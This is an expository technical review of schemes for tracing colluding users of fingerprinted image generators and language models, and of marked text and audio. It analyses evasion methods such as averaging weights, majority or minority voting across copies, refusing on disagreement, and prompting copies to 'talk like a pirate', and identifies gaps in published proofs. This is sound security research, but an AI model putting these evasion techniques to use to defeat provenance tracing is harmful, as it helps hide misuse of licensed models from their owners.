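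Short marks are unsuitable for tracing colluders among many users. If two users combine copies carrying 48-bit marks, the result should match each of them on 36 bits on average. Among 10,000 users, about 3.6 innocent ones would match at least that many by chance. With five colluders, the expected match falls to 33 bits, and about 66 innocent users would match at least that many. Doubling the mark to 96 bits would help a great deal against pairs, cutting the expected number of innocent users who match at least 75 percent of the bits from 3.6 to about 0.005. Making more pictures doesn't lengthen the mark, because they all carry the same 48 bits.

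More pictures might still help if the contested bits change from one picture to the next, because a vendor could then identify and ignore them. With two colluders, both would match the remaining 24 or so positions, which an innocent user would do about once in 17 million cases. But five colluders all agree on only about three of the 48 positions, leaving almost nothing to compare.

Fei and colleagues calculate that 48 bits could serve at most 19.8 million users with codes that differ in at least 12 positions. Their calculation concerns random reading errors. Such codes can correct at most five wrong bits, but averaging two random codes changes about 12 bits of each. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that existing marks may be too short for tracing codes, which is one reason they try a different defence.

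### Making the average useless

A vendor can also hand out copies that work individually but fail when users average them. *DeepDIST* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with classifiers. It applied transformations that leave a copy's answers unchanged and added a training term to make the transformations more secure. Combined copies fell to 10 percent accuracy on a task with ten classes and 1 percent on a task with a hundred, which is no better than guessing.

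Fei and colleagues brought the idea to image generators. They insert a small module into the decoder, the part of the generator that turns its internal representation into a picture. For an input x, the module computes

W2 (γ W1 x + β)

where W1 and W2 are layers with 128 channels, and γ and β are numbers that carry the user's fingerprint. The vendor can calculate γ and β for a new user without any retraining. It then disguises the module in three ways, using a secret key for each user:

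- Permutation puts the 128 internal channels in a different order and rearranges W2 to match.
- Scaling multiplies some parameters and divides others so that the factors cancel.
- Sign changes turn some parameters negative in combinations that also cancel.

A single channel shows why averaging fails. Suppose γ = 1 and β = 0. User A's copy has W1 = 2 and W2 = 3, and user B's has W1 = −2 and W2 = −3, so both output 6x. Both weights average to zero, so the combined channel outputs zero. Permutation causes similar damage by making the colluders average unrelated channels.

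A single copy with this defence scored an FID of 24.03, close to the unmarked generator's 23.26. Averaging two defended copies raised the FID to 79.51, compared with 23.55 for two copies without the defence. Even a mixture of 10 percent of one copy and 90 percent of the other severely damaged the pictures. Coalitions of up to 20 did no better than pairs. Three other ways of merging the weights, such as choosing each parameter at random from one of the two copies, did no better than averaging. Each of the three disguises caused heavy damage by itself, so the full defence has some redundancy.

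### Ways around the defence

The defence does not protect the fingerprint. Only about 75 percent of the averaged copy's bits still matched each colluder's, and detection stayed at 47 percent. Fei and colleagues consider this dilution unavoidable but argue that it doesn't matter, because nobody would want a generator that makes ruined pictures. But if colluders found a way to make the combined copy work again, they would be as hard to trace as before.

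Colluders might try to undo the disguises and realign their copies before averaging them. Fei and colleagues respond in an appendix by counting the possible ways to align two copies. With 128 channels, there are 128! possible orders and 2^256 sign patterns, which make more than 10^292 combinations, not counting scaling. They present this as a lower bound on the work an attacker must do.

The count shows only that trying every combination is impractical. Colluders hold complete copies of modules that do nearly the same thing, so they may be able to match the parts one at a time by comparing them, instead of guessing the whole key. The proof doesn't rule this out, and the merging methods in the experiments didn't attempt it. The results therefore show that the defence stops people who merge copies as they find them, but not that it would stop someone who knows how it works and tries to reverse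 it.

Colluders can also leave the weights unchanged and combine the copies' outputs, an attack called ensembling. The disguises have no effect on this attack because each copy works normally on its own. *DeepDIST* and the method of Fei and colleagues both target merged models.

In federated learning, however, the honest participants need to merge their work. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues reject such transformations because owners with incompatible copies could not share useful updates. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González had written more cautiously that defences which penalise the accuracy of a collusion "may not be directly applicable". An aggregator that kept every owner's key could, in principle, undo the reordering and sign changes in each update before averaging it with the others. It would then have to reapply them before returning the copies, and the owners would still receive differently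 marked models whose updates might diverge.

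## Answering with several marked language models at once

Unlike a classifier, a language model can answer in any words. To mark one, a vendor writes secret question-and-answer pairs and trains each copy to give the chosen answers to its questions. A copy's set of pairs is its fingerprint. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that look like ordinary English. One is the unfinished sentence "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". A marked copy continues it with "as enzymes in the body", which makes sense but is not the likeliest continuation. To find such answers, the method ranks the words that the unmarked model might produce next, sets aside the likeliest ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random.

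A copy can hold many pairs of this kind. Nasery and colleagues trained 24,576 of them into Llama-3.1-8B without much loss of quality. When the pairs instead matched English questions with random answers, quality fell sharply beyond 256 pairs.

Averaging the weights of marked classifiers often erased their trigger answers, but averaging may not remove the marks from language models. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, merged four models that each held 256 different question-answer pairs. The merged model still gave the trained answer to all 1,024 natural-looking questions, which would expose all four colluders. Colluders therefore have a reason to keep their copies separate, put every question to all of them and compare the answers. Where the answers differ, they may have found a pair that only some of the copies hold.

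Nasery and colleagues consider three ways for the coalition to respond. In majority voting, it gives the answer that most copies produce. In minority voting, it gives the answer that the fewest produce. In unanimous response, it answers only when all the copies agree and otherwise refuses. For a coalition of three, the results are:

| Members who hold the pair | Majority voting | Minority voting | Unanimous response |
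|---|---|---|---|
| One | ordinary answer | marked answer | refusal |
| Two | marked answer | ordinary answer | refusal |
| Three | marked answer | marked answer | marked answer |

The vendor needs copies that share some pairs and not others. If no two copies shared a pair, every pair would fall in the first row, and a coalition that voted by majority or refused would never give a marked answer. The coalition would always give the marked answer if all copies held the same pairs, but the pairs would then be only a watermark.

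### Giving each pair to a random set of copies

In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, the vendor writes M pairs for N copies and puts each pair in each copy with probability p. The vendor can release copies one at a time, because the choices for a new copy do not depend on earlier ones.

To trace a suspect model, the vendor asks it all M questions. Each time the suspect gives a marked answer, every copy that holds that question-answer pair gains a point. The vendor then names the copy with the highest score.

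The analysis assumes that the coalition has at most K members and that it gives any answer on which all its copies agree. This is the marking assumption applied to whole answers. When the copies disagree, the coalition may respond however it likes. Under these conditions, Proposition 5.3 of the paper states that

M = O(2^K K^(K+1) log(N/δ))

pairs are enough to identify at least one colluder with probability at least 1 − δ.

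The required number of pairs grows slowly with the number of copies but very steeply with the size of the coalition. For 2,048 copies and a 1 percent risk of failure, the inequalities in the proof require about 33,500 pairs against three colluders and about 26 million against five. Each copy would hold roughly 5,600 pairs for three colluders and 2.6 million for five. The larger figure is about a hundred times as many as Nasery and colleagues trained into any model.

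Their test needed far fewer pairs than the proof requires. With 2,048 copies, coalitions of three and p = 0.243, detection was nearly perfect once M exceeded 2,048, so each copy had to hold about 500 pairs. They do not state whether they trained 2,048 copies or simulated the answers.

A short calculation shows why the test succeeded. On average, all three colluders hold 0.243³ × 2,048 of the pairs, or about 29. Exactly two of them hold another 275, and exactly one holds another 856. If every copy remembers all its pairs, the expected scores are:

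| Coalition's strategy | Marked answers given | Average colluder's score | Average innocent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Minority voting | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Unanimous response | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Minority voting raises innocent scores the most. Even so, the highest of the 2,045 innocent scores would usually be about 260, well below the colluders' 315.

The proof also covers a coalition that deliberately gives some marked answers it could have avoided. Each extra answer adds a point to only one colluder's score, but also to the score of every innocent copy that holds the pair. If the extra answers are spread evenly, each one adds an average of 1/K of a point to each colluder's score and p to each innocent copy's. The vendor must therefore keep p below 1/K, or enough extra answers would let innocent copies score as high as the colluders. But a lower p leaves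 fewer pairs that all the colluders share. At p = 1/6, the value in the proof for three colluders, they would share only nine or ten of 2,048 pairs. The tested value of 0.243 lies between 1/6 and the limit of 1/3, and detection remained nearly certain against this strategy too.

### What could weaken the result

Twenty-nine shared pairs are enough to trace colluders only if their copies retain most of them. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model holding 1,024 pairs on ordinary instructions, it retained 77 percent of them. If three copies each lost 23 percent independently, all three would retain about 13 of the 29 pairs, which is enough to trace a coalition that refuses to answer when its models disagree. If each retained only 60 percent, about six shared pairs would remain. An innocent copy has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of holding all six, so among 2,045 innocent copies there would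 be a substantial risk that at least one would tie with the colluders. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

The scoring rule also has no minimum score, so the vendor would accuse someone even if the suspect were an unmarked model. The unmarked model gives the chosen answers with an average probability of 1.4 percent. If it picked its words at random according to their probabilities, it would produce about 29 of the 2,048 marked answers, and the highest customer score would be about 15. A vendor would need a threshold for accusations, as in the schemes based on Tardos codes.

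An investigation may also make the pairs unusable for later ones. Nasery and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, a vendor must assume that a pair becomes public once someone has tested it. Tracing one suspect means asking all 2,048 questions, which could expose every other customer's fingerprint because they all consist of pairs from the same set.

### What refusal costs the coalition

A coalition that refuses to answer whenever its models disagree gives the fewest marked answers, but its refusals are easy to notice. In the example above, it would refuse about 1,130 of the vendor's 2,048 questions, or 55 percent. The questions are harmless sentence openings, which a normal service would have no reason to refuse.

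The ordinary answers also help the vendor. A refusing coalition gives an ordinary answer only if none of its members holds the pair, which happens for about 888 questions. A typical innocent copy holds about 216 of those 888 pairs, and the colluders' copies hold none. A vendor who recognised the strategy could therefore clear almost every innocent customer. The scoring rule of Nasery and colleagues does not use this evidence because it counts only marked answers. Copies can forget pairs, so the vendor would have to count how many of the 888 pairs were assigned to a customer's copy and not clear the customer because of a single one.

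Refusing to answer can also drive away the coalition's own users. Copies with different training may word an ordinary answer differently, and under a strict rule the coalition would refuse whenever they did. A looser comparison would allow different wordings but might miss a marked answer that differs by a single word.

Running several models also costs money. Cheng and colleagues note in *OML* that refusing to answer when the models disagree takes at least K times the computing of a single copy, and majority voting takes at least K/2 times, rounded up. Nasery and colleagues conclude that only small coalitions make economic sense. This is reasonable to expect of a commercial service with many users, but less so of someone who needs only a few answers and cares more about staying hidden.

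### Other ways to share the pairs

The main scheme in *OML* narrows down a list of suspects. Suppose the vendor expects at most two colluders. It divides the copies into three groups. For each group, it writes one pair and gives it to every copy *outside* that group. Two colluders can belong to at most two groups, so at least one group contains neither of them. Both colluders hold the pair withheld from that group, so they both give the marked answer. The vendor clears the group and repeats the test with a different division.

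For K colluders the vendor uses K + 1 groups. If it could choose new groups after each answer, it would need about K(K+1) log₂ N questions, or 132 for three colluders among 2,048 copies. In practice it must train the pairs into the copies before releasing them, so it prepares many random divisions in advance. Cheng and colleagues show that the number of pairs is then on the order of

(K² log N + K⁴ log K) log(1/δ)

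This grows with log N, like the bound of Nasery and colleagues, but rises much less steeply with K. The scheme also aims to identify the whole coalition, not just one member.

These advantages depend on the coalition following a simple rule. The scheme works if the coalition refuses to answer when its models disagree. Cheng and colleagues also claim that it works against majority voting by up to 2K − 1 colluders, but their procedure can clear a guilty customer. Suppose colluder A is in the first group and colluders B and C are in the second. B and C hold the pair withheld from the first group, so they outvote A and the coalition gives the marked answer. The vendor then clears the first group, including A.

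*OML* proposes separate pairs for every possible set of K copies to handle a coalition that may respond in any way. There are about 1.43 billion sets of three among 2,048 copies, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the number of pairs would be prohibitive. *Scalable Fingerprinting*, by several of the same researchers, uses random assignment to handle the same kind of coalition with thousands of pairs.

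Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, focus mainly on proving ownership. They use a cryptographic function to choose each answer from a list of 256, so that nobody can pass off a model's existing behaviour as a mark. To resist collusion, they propose that every two copies share at least two question-and-answer pairs, and they calculate that N copies need at least N(N−1) pairs in total. For 2,048 copies, that is 4,192,256 pairs, with 4,094 in each copy.

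The total is so large because the calculation assigns each pair to only two copies. With random assignment at p = 0.243, any two copies share about 121 pairs from a pool of 2,048. A pair held by only two copies also fails against three colluders who refuse to answer when their models disagree, because the third model doesn't hold the pair. Russinovich and colleagues did not test their design against collusion.

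They did test the pairs of Nasery and colleagues against a simpler evasion, in which a model's operator adds an instruction such as "talk like a pirate" to every question. The model then gave fewer than 10 percent of the marked answers. An optional training setting raised this to about 90 percent, but the model then seemed to follow ordinary instructions less reliably. Nasery and colleagues had reported a smaller drop, to about 55 percent, and a recovery to over 98 percent after training with such instructions. A coalition with three copies could add the same instruction to all of them. If each copy then gave only a tenth of its marked answers, independently of the others, all three would almost never give the same marked answer.

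### Models from different owners

All these defences require one vendor to decide which copies share which pairs. A company can't train its secret pairs into a competitor's model. If someone combines models from three companies, only one will have been trained on any given pair, so both majority voting and refusal will suppress the marked answer. Averaging the models' probabilities for the next word can have a similar effect, because the other models give the marked answer a low probability.

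Tests of merged weights do not show whether a mark would survive voting. Nasery and colleagues averaged a marked Llama model in equal parts with an unmarked version that Llama's maker had trained to follow instructions, and 61 percent of the pairs survived. When the marked model contributed only a fifth, 11 percent survived. Merging needs models with matching weights, whereas voting works with models of any design and discards the dissenting answer entirely. To trace models combined by voting, rival companies would have to agree on a common set of pairs and train it into all their models, and none of these schemes provides for that.

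### Pooling marked text or recordings

Users can also collude without having a copy of the model. Suppose three people use the same online chatbot, which marks its text differently for each account, and combine passages from its answers into one document. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) prove that a provider can trace such a document to at least one of them, with a negligible chance of accusing an innocent user.

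The method builds on an existing way of marking text so that anyone with a secret key can detect the mark. The provider gives each user a codeword of L bits and creates two keys for each position, one for 0 and one for 1. It marks a user's text with the L keys that match that user's codeword. To read a document, it checks which keys' marks are present. If every colluder has a 0 at some position, none of their text carries the mark for a 1 there, so the marking assumption holds. The provider can then apply a tracing code of the kind Boneh and Shaw introduced.

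Resisting collusion requires a longer text. For n users and c colluders, the document must contain recognisable versions of about c² log²(c) log(n) λ blocks of the model's output. A block is a stretch of text with enough randomness to hold a mark, and λ sets the level of cryptographic security. Going from a thousand users to a million doubles the number of blocks, and going from ten colluders to twenty multiplies it by about seven. The guarantee still holds if the users edit the text, as long as enough blocks stay close to the original. The main theorems also require marks that are undetectable without the key.

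Pasting passages together leaves much of each user's marked text intact, but averaging recordings mixes the marks throughout. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* reports that averaging just two users' copies of a recording defeated tracing in most trials on all five systems tested.
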